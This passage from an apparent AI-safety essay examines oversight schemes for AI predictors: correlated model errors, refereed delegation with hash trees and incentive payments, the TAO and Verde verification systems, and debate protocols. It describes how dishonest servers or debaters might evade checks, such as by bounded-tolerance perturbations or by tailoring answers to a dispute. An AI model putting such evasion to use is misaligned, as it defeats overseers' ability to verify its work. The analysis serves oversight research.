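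Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared the overlap in two models' mistakes with the overlap expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. The mistakes grew more alike as accuracy rose. This is a problem for the descent, because the models most likely to be nearly good are also the least likely to expose each other's remaining errors.

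#### Shared errors or hard questions?

Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others, so even unrelated models often fail on the same ones. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used and added question difficulty to the baseline. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

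Jo and colleagues also found that their correction can mistake a misconception shared by all the models for a hard question, because it has to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models did not appear to be correlated with each other. The correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether shared misconceptions or hard questions were the right explanation for their main dataset.

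If both predictors give the same wrong answer, the descent fails because there is no difference to follow, whether they learned the same falsehood or the question was merely tricky. The raw rate of identical mistakes therefore matters more here than the excess over a baseline. The cause still affects how well these figures apply to Hugh's tree. Its local steps are supposed to be easy, so if difficulty explains most shared errors, those errors should be rarer there than on an exam.

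In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they set a baseline for each pair of models by using the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a given question coincide. On average, the pairs agreed on wrong answers more than this baseline predicted, by about 14% of the largest possible excess.

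Their results also suggest that the choice of pair matters. They measured how differently two models write by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's, after correcting for character frequency. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half the excess of the pairs that wrote most alike. How much the models' answers differed in meaning had almost no effect on the excess.

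#### How often a mistake would go unnoticed

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better in 400 cases where the right choice was known. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Because there were only two options, any two judges who were both wrong about a case had made the same choice.

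We can turn this into a rough figure for the descent. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong in nearly 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. So when one is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time. If two predictors behaved like this at the root, more than half of one predictor's wrong answers would go undisputed. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

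Choosing a second model from another company may not help. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download. That pairing would produce more disputes, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so the descent would often stop at one of the small model's mistakes and leave the leading model's error unexamined.

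Results on forecasting questions are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction, but this affects human forecasters too.

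The worst choice of second predictor is probably another copy of the same model. Ding analysed an experiment in which students asked models the same question 50 times (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026). On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in nearly half of those cases the answer was wrong. Two samples from such a model would seldom disagree, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

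#### Adding more models

Using more models makes it more likely that at least one is right about a given question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

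The descent has an advantage over voting because it does not count how many predictors are on each side. A good predictor would beat any of the others even if all fourteen agreed with each other. But being right about an exam question falls far short of being a good predictor, and a different model may be right each time.

There are also questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. Chen also estimated this rate from how often pairs of models fail together and got only about 2.3%, so measurements of pairs can underestimate how often a large group fails together. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and the models may have given different wrong answers to some of them. In that case they would still disagree, but none of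 them would have the right answer.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models all gave the same wrong answer on between 2% and 3% of 198 science questions. In one case, all four followed the same convention about units and gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the expected answer was the same quantity expressed per gram.

Conventions like this are a particular problem when predicting a human, which none of these studies tested. A predictor has to give the answer Hugh would give, and he may not follow the standard convention. If he counts 1 as a prime, as some people do, two models that know the standard definition will probably both predict that he would say it isn't. Both predictions would be wrong, but because the models agree, the descent would never lead to asking him.

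## The same search applied to computer programs

Two language models can make the same wrong prediction about how Hugh defines a prime number. With a computer program, nobody has to guess, because the code determines every step and anyone can run a disputed step to see what it does. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have searched programs in ways that resemble the descent. They have proved theorems about these searches, and some have built working systems and measured the resources they use.

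### Asking a programmer about each call

Ehud Shapiro introduced algorithmic debugging in the early 1980s. Most programs consist of procedures that call one another, so the calls in a single run form a tree much like Hugh's. The debugger starts at a call that returned a wrong result and prompts the programmer to check whether the calls directly below it returned the right ones. If one of them was wrong, the debugger moves to that call and repeats the process. It stops at a call that returned a wrong result even though every call directly below it was right. The mistake must then be in that procedure's own code.

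Suppose a program counts the primes from 0 to 15 by splitting the range in half, as Hugh did, and returns 7 because it treats 15 as prime. The debugger asks the programmer whether the counts for 0 to 7 and 8 to 15 are correct, then continues down to the number 15. This takes up to eight judgments, while the descent needed only one human answer. The programmer also has to judge results near the top of the tree, which Hugh could not do for a count of 100-bit primes. But the debugger doesn't need a second program for comparison, so it can find mistakes that two predictors would share.

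### Two servers and a weak client

Refereed delegation uses a second computer in place of the programmer's judgment. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client who gives a program too large for their own machine to several servers, without trusting any of them. The method guarantees the right result as long as at least one server is honest, meaning it runs the program correctly and answers the client's questions truthfully. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by the same researchers, adds a version that needs only one round of questions but works for a narrower class of computations.

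The forerunner of this work is a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, *Making games short*. In it, two players with unlimited computing power try to convince a referee who has little, one that the answer to a question is yes and the other that it is no. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) reports that Feige and Kilian showed that with enough rounds of messages, the referee can settle any question that a computer could answer in exponential time. However, no real server has unlimited power, and the method requires a lot of work from the honest player. In refereed delegation, an honest server only has to run the program and keep a record of the run.

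A program runs in steps, and each step changes the computer's state, which is everything in its memory at that moment. If the servers start from the same state but finish with different results, their states must match before some step and differ after it. The client finds that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps, as in the search of a long chain of Hughs.

Suppose a program checks the numbers from 0 to 15 one at a time and adds 1 to a total for each prime. It takes 16 steps, and its state consists of the next number to check and the total so far. Server A runs the program correctly and returns 6. Server B returns 7 because it counts 9 as a prime.

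| Steps completed | A's total | B's total | Steps that may contain the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 7 | 1 to 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 5 | 6 | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 and 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Step 10 checks the number 9. The client starts from the state both servers gave for the end of step 9, where the total is 4, and runs step 10 itself. Because 9 is 3 times 3, the total stays at 4. B claimed it rose to 5, so the client rejects B and accepts A's answer of 6.

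After comparing the two final results, the client needed four more comparisons. A program with a trillion steps would need only about 40. B cannot avoid the search by giving strange answers, because any state it reports for a midpoint either matches A's or differs from it. Either way, the client is left with a shorter stretch of steps where A and B agree at the start and disagree at the end.

### How hashes stop a server from changing its story

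A real program's state can fill many gigabytes, which is too much to send to the client at every comparison, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The function must be collision resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. If two servers send the same hash, the client can therefore treat their states as identical without seeing them.

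Because the search compares hashes, the client must ask for part of the state at the end to run the disputed step, and a server could lie about it. In the example, both servers sent the same hash for the state after step 9, in which the total is 4. When the client asks for that state, B could claim that the total was already 5. Step 10 would leave it at 5, which matches what B reported for that step, so B would appear to be right. The client can detect the lie because a state with a total of 5 does not produce the hash that B sent earlier.

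The servers also need to commit to the whole run before the search begins. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this with a Merkle tree, or hash tree. Each server arranges the record of its run as a table with one row for the state at each step, and divides each row into small blocks. It hashes every block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains for the row. It combines the row hashes in the same way. Changing any block in the table would change the single hash at the top.

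The client can now search the hash tree directly. If the servers' top hashes differ, the client asks each server for the two hashes below and checks that they combine to give the one above. It moves to the left-hand hash if the servers differ there, and otherwise to the right-hand one. It repeats this until it reaches the first block on which the records disagree. The client then asks for the part of the previous state that the disputed step uses, checks it against the hashes, and runs the step.

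The client has little work to do. In a table with a million rows, each with a million blocks, about 40 levels separate the top hash from any one block, so the client can check a block with about 40 hash calculations. Each step changes only a small part of the state, so a server only has to recalculate the hashes above that part instead of hashing the whole state again.

Canetti and colleagues proved that this method works for any program that runs in a reasonable time and with any collision-resistant hash function. An honest server's record is correct, so its hashes are always consistent and its result for the disputed step is right. The other server reports a different result from the same starting point, so it fails either a hash check or the client's own run of the step, unless it can find a collision. Kong and colleagues put the probability of finding one in t units of work at no more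 than t²/2ⁿ, where n measures the strength of the hash function. If n is 256, even 2⁸⁰ units of work would succeed less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

The theorem has the same form as the result for one good predictor, with an honest server in the predictor's place. But being an honest server is much easier than being a good predictor, because a server that runs the program as instructed gets the right answer, while a predictor can report its best guess about Hugh and still be wrong.

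### Paying two servers that would both cheat

The guarantee does not hold if every server is dishonest. The search and the final check will still pick one server, which could be any of them, and the client will accept its wrong result. Two servers owned by profit-seeking companies might both prefer to invent an answer, because running a large program costs money.

Kong and colleagues designed payments that make honesty the better choice for both servers. Each server commits to its result, the number of steps the program took, and the top hash of its record. If the two commitments match, the client pays each server the cost of running the program plus a small bonus b. If they differ, the client starts the arbitration and pays a loser nothing. It pays each winner 2b plus twice the greatest cost an honest server could face, including the cost of answering questions during arbitration.

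This example of the formulas is not from the paper. Running the program costs 100, arbitration adds 1, the bonus is 10, and inventing an answer costs nothing. Servers whose commitments match receive 110 each, and a winner receives 222.

| What the servers do | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both run the program | 10 | 10 |
| Both submit the same invented record | 110 | 110 |
| A runs the program and B invents a record | 121 | 0 |
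| Both invent different records, and A wins | 222 | 0 |

The servers would do best by agreeing on an invented record, but that agreement isn't stable. If A secretly runs the program instead, its profit rises from 110 to 121. Once A runs the program, B would get nothing for an invented record and 10 for running the program, so B does better by running it too.

The large payment also covers the case where both servers invent different records. However the arbitration chooses between them, it almost never names two winners. The servers therefore share at most about 222, so at least one of them can expect no more than about 111. That server would make 121 by running the program, because an honest server always wins. The client doesn't need the arbitration to give a sensible result when both servers are dishonest, because at least one of them then has a reason to change its behaviour.

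Kong and colleagues proved that in every Nash equilibrium, a situation where neither server can gain by changing its strategy alone, both servers run the program and submit the correct commitment. The proof covers servers that choose their strategies at random and servers that talk beforehand, as long as they can't make binding agreements, such as a promise to share the payments later. When both servers behave as expected, the client only has to check that their commitments match.

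Because paying two servers to run every program is expensive, some systems pay one server and let others challenge its result. TrueBit, which uses the Ethereum blockchain to manage such challenges, takes a deposit from the server and keeps it if a challenge succeeds. According to Kong and colleagues, servers in this system would still skip the work and report a random answer with a small probability. If servers almost never cheated, checking them would cost more than it earned.

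*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds random audits, which users pay for through their fees. If an audit or a challenge catches a cheating server 5% of the time, and honest servers are never wrongly penalised, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what the server saves by cheating.

These payments work because any server can get the right answer with enough computing. But a predictor that can't predict what Hugh would say can't get the right answer by running his tree.

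### Running the search on real programs

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin, which applies refereed delegation to ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Developers later used the idea for blockchains. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process Ethereum transactions away from the main blockchain, accept a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. A challenge starts a search that narrows the dispute to one machine instruction.

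Neural networks are harder to search because their states are large and their calculations run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking both the training and the use of these networks. The system finds the training step where two servers diverge, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, where they differ. The client repeats only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

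Saving the model's state after every training step would take too much time and storage, so the servers save it only at intervals. In a dispute, they rerun the disputed interval and save more states within it. With 20 saved states at each level, three levels cover 8,000 training steps, and the servers repeat less than 6% of the training. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, this takes a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100 saved states at each level, they repeat less than 1.1% but need several terabytes. The servers send all the hashes for a level at once, because there are so few that comparing them together is quicker than repeatedly halving the interval.

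#### When two honest servers get different numbers

The proof assumes that two honest servers always get exactly the same result, but on different GPUs they often don't. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would round 100.8 to 101. GPUs divide long sums among many processors, and different GPU models divide them in different ways. Even a tiny difference in the result produces a different hash, so the client could mistake an honest server for a dishonest one.

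Arun and colleagues solve this with software called RepOps, which makes every GPU perform the additions within each sum in the same order, while independent calculations still run in parallel. Their measurements show that RepOps is slower than standard software.

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
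| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The client also pays for the computation at least twice, because two servers perform it. A cryptographic proof would let a single server show that it ran a program correctly, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. However, RepOps works only when each server uses a single GPU, and large models usually need many.

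Yao and colleagues let the results differ slightly instead. Their system, TAO, runs the model on a server with standard software, and adds only about 0.3% to the running time in the version they tested. A challenger who gets a noticeably different result can search the model's operations in rounds, each time looking for the first part of the calculation where the difference is larger than normal rounding would produce.

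To measure how much each operation's results normally vary, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four kinds of GPU, then allowed three times the variation they recorded. They also calculated a theoretical limit on each operation's rounding error. For the language models they tested, the theoretical limits were 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured ones.

Once the search reaches a single operation, both sides have agreed on its inputs, so small differences from earlier in the calculation no longer matter. The descent can handle differences in wording similarly. If the operation's disputed result falls outside the theoretical limit, the server loses. If it falls inside, a small committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured limits. This requires an honest majority on the committee, which the original method doesn't need.

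A tolerance also weakens the proof. A dishonest server could make a small change to every operation, keeping each one inside the limit, and hope that together they change the model's final answer. Yao and colleagues tried this attack, using an optimisation method to find the most damaging changes. When they had to stay within the measured limits, they failed in all 1,250 attempts on each of three models. Within the theoretical limits, they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts in some groups of tests on Qwen3-8B, a language model. The system raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. These results are encouraging, but they show only that one kind of attack failed on these models.

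Resolving a dispute in this system takes a manageable amount of computation. When each round divided the calculation in two, the search took 11 to 13 rounds across four models, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run. Dividing the calculation into 12 or more parts each round reduced the search to about three rounds on BERT-large, one of the language models.

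### A program that asks a human

In all these systems, the client can run the disputed step, but in Hugh's tree only Hugh can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves the theorem closest to this case. Its program can send questions to an oracle, which stands for human judgment and returns answers without showing how it reached them. One example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can be expensive and a person would have to judge every passage.

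Two AI systems, A and B, argue about the program's output before a much weaker verifier. A claims that the output is yes, and B disputes it. They follow this protocol:

1. A writes out a transcript of the whole run, with one entry for each step.
2. B names one step that A supposedly got wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and performs the step. If the step is a question for the oracle, the verifier asks a human. A wins if its entry was right, and B wins if it was wrong.

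A protocol like this needs completeness and soundness. Completeness c means that if the correct output is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness s means that if the correct output is no, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to s, whatever A does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that when the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

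If the correct output is yes, an honest A can write a transcript with no mistakes, and any step B names will pass the check. If the correct output is no, any transcript that ends in yes contains a wrong step, which an honest B can find by running the program and then name. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

For a program that runs for T steps, an honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly more than running the program. The verifier asks the oracle at most one question, and its work grows in proportion to l log T, where l is the length of an oracle question. For a program with a million steps, log T is only about 20.

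The paper also gives a version based on halving. A states what the program's memory contained halfway through the run, B says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. The verifier still asks the oracle at most one question, but it must read a full memory state in every round, so its work grows with the amount of memory the program uses.

These results depend on competition between the two systems. Other methods let a single untrusted system prove its answer to a weak verifier, but they rely on knowing the exact code behind every step, and their main theorems don't hold in general when a program can query a black box, called an oracle. The debate protocol still works with an oracle because the verifier only needs the oracle's answer to one question, not how the oracle produced it.

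#### Applying the theorem to Hugh's tree

We can turn Hugh's tree into such a program, although the paper does not do this. The program would send each question to the oracle, pass the sub-questions to further copies of Hugh, and return their answers. Each oracle answer is a single bit, so the program would have to ask for a longer reply one bit at a time. If A claimed there are seven primes from 0 to 15, its transcript would contain a mistake. B could point to the entry for 15, and Hugh would say that 15 isn't prime.

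The theorem covers only trees small enough to write out in full. A computer could store a transcript of the ten-level tree, which would have more than a billion entries, but no computer could store one of the 100-bit prime tree, which would have about 10³⁰. The descent never needs a full transcript, but it depends on predictors that can give the right answer at the root without working through everything below, and the theorem does not show that such predictors exist.

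An honest debater also has to know what the human would say at every step of the program. In practice, it would have to predict this from what it learned in training, so the theorem relies on something very similar to a good predictor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. They leave open whether approximate knowledge of human judgment would be enough, and what happens if the human's answers are sometimes wrong.

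#### Predictors make no commitments

Predictors of Hugh have no built-in equivalent of the servers' hash trees, so a predictor that can see how the search has gone so far can adjust each answer to suit its position in the dispute. The debate paper's cross-examination rules partly solve this by letting the verifier question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate. With a language model, this can be as simple as removing the earlier messages before asking the next question, so that the model can't tailor its answer to the dispute. If the model's software is also fixed and involves no randomness, it will give the same answer whenever it receives the same question.

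This stops a predictor from changing its answer to one question, whereas a hash tree commits a server to a complete record from the program's input to its final result. If the result is wrong, some step in that record must be wrong. A predictor could make a similar commitment only by answering every question in the tree, which would defeat the purpose of predicting. Instead, it predicts the root answer separately, so that answer need not follow from the ones it gives lower down.

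## Whether a predictor's answer agrees with its answers to the parts

A predictor might count four primes from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15, expect Hugh to add them and get 6, and still answer 7 for the whole range. The proof that the descent ends at a disputed step assumes self-consistency, which rules this out. Without that assumption, the search can run out of questions to ask Hugh before the dispute is settled.

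### How an error reaches the root

Christiano noted in his Arbital article that a deep error spreads upward if the predictor also predicts that it will make the error. The predictor B that counted 15 as a prime and answered 7 at the root met this condition, because at node 111 it predicted that Hugh would receive its own counts of 0 and 1.

If B instead makes this forecast as though the count for 15 will be correct, it answers 0 at node 111, and its answers higher up are also correct, including the 6 at the root. The error stays at the bottom of the tree, so B's answer of 0 at node 111 disagrees with its answers to the parts, which add up to 1.

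B could also be right about every number and every addition and still answer 7 at the root. A wrong root answer can therefore come from either a wrong prediction of one of Hugh's steps or a contradiction between an answer and its parts, and Hugh can correct only the wrong prediction.

Christiano thought that solving his problem required a predictor that could forecast its own behaviour. He pointed out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data, generally can't predict itself or a larger system that contains it. He suggested that the model should instead be a "reflective oracle machine", a theoretical device that can make predictions about environments containing devices like itself.

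Early language models were poor at predicting themselves. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, gave models the beginning of a text with five possible continuations and asked which one they would write. The smaller GPT-3 models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The largest, davinci-003, chose its own continuation in 26% to 31% of cases on Wikipedia text. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on everyday dialogue when the continuations were six words long. These models are several generations old, and recognising a six-word continuation is a different task from predicting a wrong answer.

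### A dispute with nothing to ask

Suppose A answers 6 at the root and B answers 7. Both count four primes in the lower half and two in the upper half, and both expect Hugh to add these and get 6. The descent therefore has no disputed sub-answer to follow. Giving Hugh the 4 and the 2 would also be pointless, because both predictors expect the same reply.

The procedure can still settle the matter by comparing B's 7 with the 6 that B predicts Hugh will reach. A simple program can do this without adding, because it only checks whether B's two outputs differ. In Taylor's form, the 6 is the answer that both predictors already gave to the second question, W, during the descent, so the check needs no extra predictor calls or human answer. Since A and B agree on W but differ on X, at least one of them must be inconsistent. If A had answered 5 at the root, both would be inconsistent.

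If one predictor is good, we can use this check to decide the dispute. A good predictor is always self-consistent, so the procedure can safely remove any predictor whose answer to X differs from the agreed answer to W. With this rule, which is not in Taylor's comment, the result for one good predictor holds even if the other predictor is not self-consistent.

If neither predictor is good, the rule can remove the one with the right answer. Suppose both predictors wrongly count 1 as a prime, so both give 5 for the lower half and 2 for the upper half, and expect Hugh to answer 7 given those counts. B answers 7 at the root. A answers 6, perhaps because the number of primes below 16 appeared in its training data. The rule removes A and accepts B because A's answer is inconsistent with its answers to the parts, even though 6 is correct.

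Language models sometimes behave like A. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a question correctly when asked directly, but could not supply the intermediate facts when asked for them step by step. They suggest that such answers come from shortcuts.

### How often language models contradict themselves

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed a question that combined two facts even when they could answer a separate question about each fact. They called this problem the compositionality gap.

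Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models, using tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Among the cases where a model gets both steps right, the gap is the share where it gets the combined question wrong. Across four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

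Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer inside a small Llama model. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the opposite appeared partway through the calculation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even though the year was correct. This may explain why a model's answer can disagree with its answers to the parts. If the model reaches the year without using the director's name, a mistake about the name doesn't affect the year.

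The gap counts only cases in which both parts are right, so it doesn't quite measure the agreement that the descent depends on. Chen and colleagues came closer with 400 nested arithmetic problems. For (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they would ask a model for 2 × 3, put its reply into the original problem, and check whether the final answer stayed the same. Even GPT-4 passed less than half the time. However, they counted a pass only when the reply for the part was also correct, so a predictor that made a mistake on a part and carried it into its final answer would fail, even though it is self-consistent in the sense that matters for the descent.

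Madhwal and colleagues compared models' direct answers with their step-by-step answers, whether or not the answers to the parts were right. They gave nine models 1,433 multi-step factual questions and checked by hand that every breakdown into sub-questions was valid. In one version of the test, the model received each sub-question alone, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question, much as a copy of Hugh would. Another model judged whether the direct and step-by-step answers meant the same thing. Even the leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave matching answers only about 70% of the time.

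A contradiction is good evidence of a mistake somewhere. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, ran a similar test on two-step questions, such as who was First Lady when the Second World War ended. Across 12 models and four sets of questions, models whose answers agreed more often with their answers to the parts were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. Asking a model the same question ten times and measuring how much its answers varied worked about as well on two of the sets, but the correlation fell below 0.5 on the other two. Repeating a question doesn't expose a model that is confidently wrong, because it gives the same wrong answer every time, but splitting the question can.

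These studies each compare a model with itself. For the descent, we would also need to know how often two models answer a question differently but agree on its breakdown, every sub-answer and how to combine them. None of the studies measured this. They also supplied the breakdown or took it from the model's own reasoning, so none tested whether a model can predict the sub-questions a particular person would ask.

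### Rejecting the predictor or composing its answer

The obvious response is to reject any predictor that contradicts itself. Another is to ignore its direct answer and use the one composed from its parts. The results for GPT-5.1 from Madhwal and colleagues show what each would cost on six sets of questions. (The last column is calculated from a ratio they report.)

| Question set | Direct answers that are right | Composed answers that are right | Right direct answers that the composed answer contradicts |
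|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 86% | 82% | 3% |
| Bamboogle | 85% | 87% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 71% | 14% |
| FRAMES | 72% | 66% | 16% |
| CRAG | 65% | 62% | 8% |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 46% | 24% |

Rejecting GPT-5.1's direct answer whenever it disagreed with the answer composed from the parts would discard nearly a quarter of its correct answers on MuSiQue, the hardest set. Using the composed answer instead would make it less accurate on five of the six sets. Weaker models gained much more from composing. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on Bamboogle, for example, rose from 32% to 61%.

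When the leading models' direct answers conflicted with those they gave after working through a full list of sub-questions, both answers were wrong in 67% of cases. In those cases, splitting the question revealed that the model lacked the knowledge to answer it but could not supply that knowledge.

A predictor is also more likely to be rejected as the tree gets deeper. If its answers agreed with its answers to the parts at 70% of nodes, and the failures were independent, it would pass a check at all four splits on the way to the number 15 only 24% of the time. To have an even chance of passing 100 such checks, it could contradict itself at no more than about 0.7% of nodes. Hugh's steps should be easier than these trivia questions, so predictors might contradict themselves less often on them. But Bottman and colleagues, who tested only two-step chains, expect agreement to decline in longer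 ones.

Composing the answer makes the root consistent by definition, but contradictions can remain lower in the tree. If we replace B's 7 with the sum of its counts for the two halves, each of those counts is still a direct forecast that may contradict the counts below it. Removing every contradiction would mean composing the whole tree from the bottom, which a computer might manage for the ten-level tree but not for the 100-bit prime tree. Small errors also matter more, because the composed answer is certain to be right only if every step is right. With an independent error rate of one in a billion per step, the ten-level tree would be free of errors only about a third of the time.

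### Training for consistency

We could instead train a predictor so that its direct answers agree with its answers to the parts. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, did this without correct answers for the harder problems. They had a model solve the parts of a problem, combined its solutions by a fixed rule, and trained it to give the combined answer directly. They then repeated this with longer problems.

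The method works when the parts are more reliable than the whole. Shin and colleagues proved that the error rate of the combined answers is at most the sum of two rates: how often at least one part is wrong, and how often the rule gives a wrong result from correct parts. If this sum is lower than the model's error rate when it answers directly, the combined answers are better examples to learn from. HCH defines the right answer as the one Hugh would reach by combining correct parts, so the second rate would count only mistaken predictions of how he combines them.

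Their experiments show how much the accuracy of a combined answer depends on the accuracy of the answers to the parts. In one task, small models found routes through grids of connected rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. On MuSiQue questions, the combined answers in the first round of training were right 45% of the time for a model with 2 billion parameters and 65% for one with 9 billion. Training still made both models more accurate, but if the larger model learned to match its combined answers perfectly, it would be wrong in about a third of these cases.

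Gaps in the training examples also lowered accuracy. Shin and colleagues trained a model to write chains of computer commands, and it got 88% of chains right when the training chains included all the commands, but 46% when it was trained on the commands only one at a time. A predictor of Hugh would have similar gaps in its training, because nobody could train it on more than a tiny part of a large tree. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the trained models' answers still disagreed with their answers to the parts.

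Consistency is also a poor goal by itself. A predictor is consistent at every node of the prime tree if it always answers that there are 0 primes and predicts that Hugh will add 0 and 0 to get 0. Bottman and colleagues advise against using their measure as a standalone training target.

#### Evidence from forecasting

A forecaster's probabilities for related events also have to fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists many of the conditions they must meet. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and an event can't be more likely than an event it implies. As with a predictor's answers to a question and its parts, we can check these conditions without knowing what will happen.

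Most models get excellent scores on two simple consistency checks in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), one of which tests whether a model gives a bitcoin price above $220,000 a higher probability than one above $200,000. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that contradictions were common and often sizable in forecasts about the stock market. They were worse when the events had many logical connections, even for models that did better on simpler tasks. Hugh's tree would be closer to this case than to the simple checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem.

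Training a model to forecast better can make it more consistent, but unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training reduced one measure of contradictions by 15% overall and by 75% for the probability that two events both happen, but the probabilities the model gave to events and their opposites became less consistent.

Forecasts are easy to make consistent. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, we can subtract 10 percentage points from each to get 60% and 40%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of correction with two others on forecasts from GPT-5.1. They measured accuracy by the Brier score (lower is better), which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes.

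| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | 2.8% lower | 100% |
| An untrained language model revises the forecasts | 4.0% higher | 100% |
| A trained language model revises the forecasts | 9.3% lower | 82% to 90% |

The trained model read GPT-5.1's reasoning for each forecast as well as the probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. We can see from the numbers that forecasts conflict, but we need other evidence to tell which one is wrong. Likewise, when a predictor answers 7 for the whole range and 4 and 2 for the halves, we can't determine by arithmetic alone whether to lower the 7 or raise the 2.

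### Predictors that notice a dispute

So far, we have treated each predictor as a fixed function without memory, so its answer depends only on the text of the question. This makes it much easier to examine, because we can ask about the whole and the parts in any order, or on different days, and what we learn still holds when a dispute begins. If B answers 7 for the whole range and 4 and 2 for the halves, we will see the contradiction whichever question we ask first.

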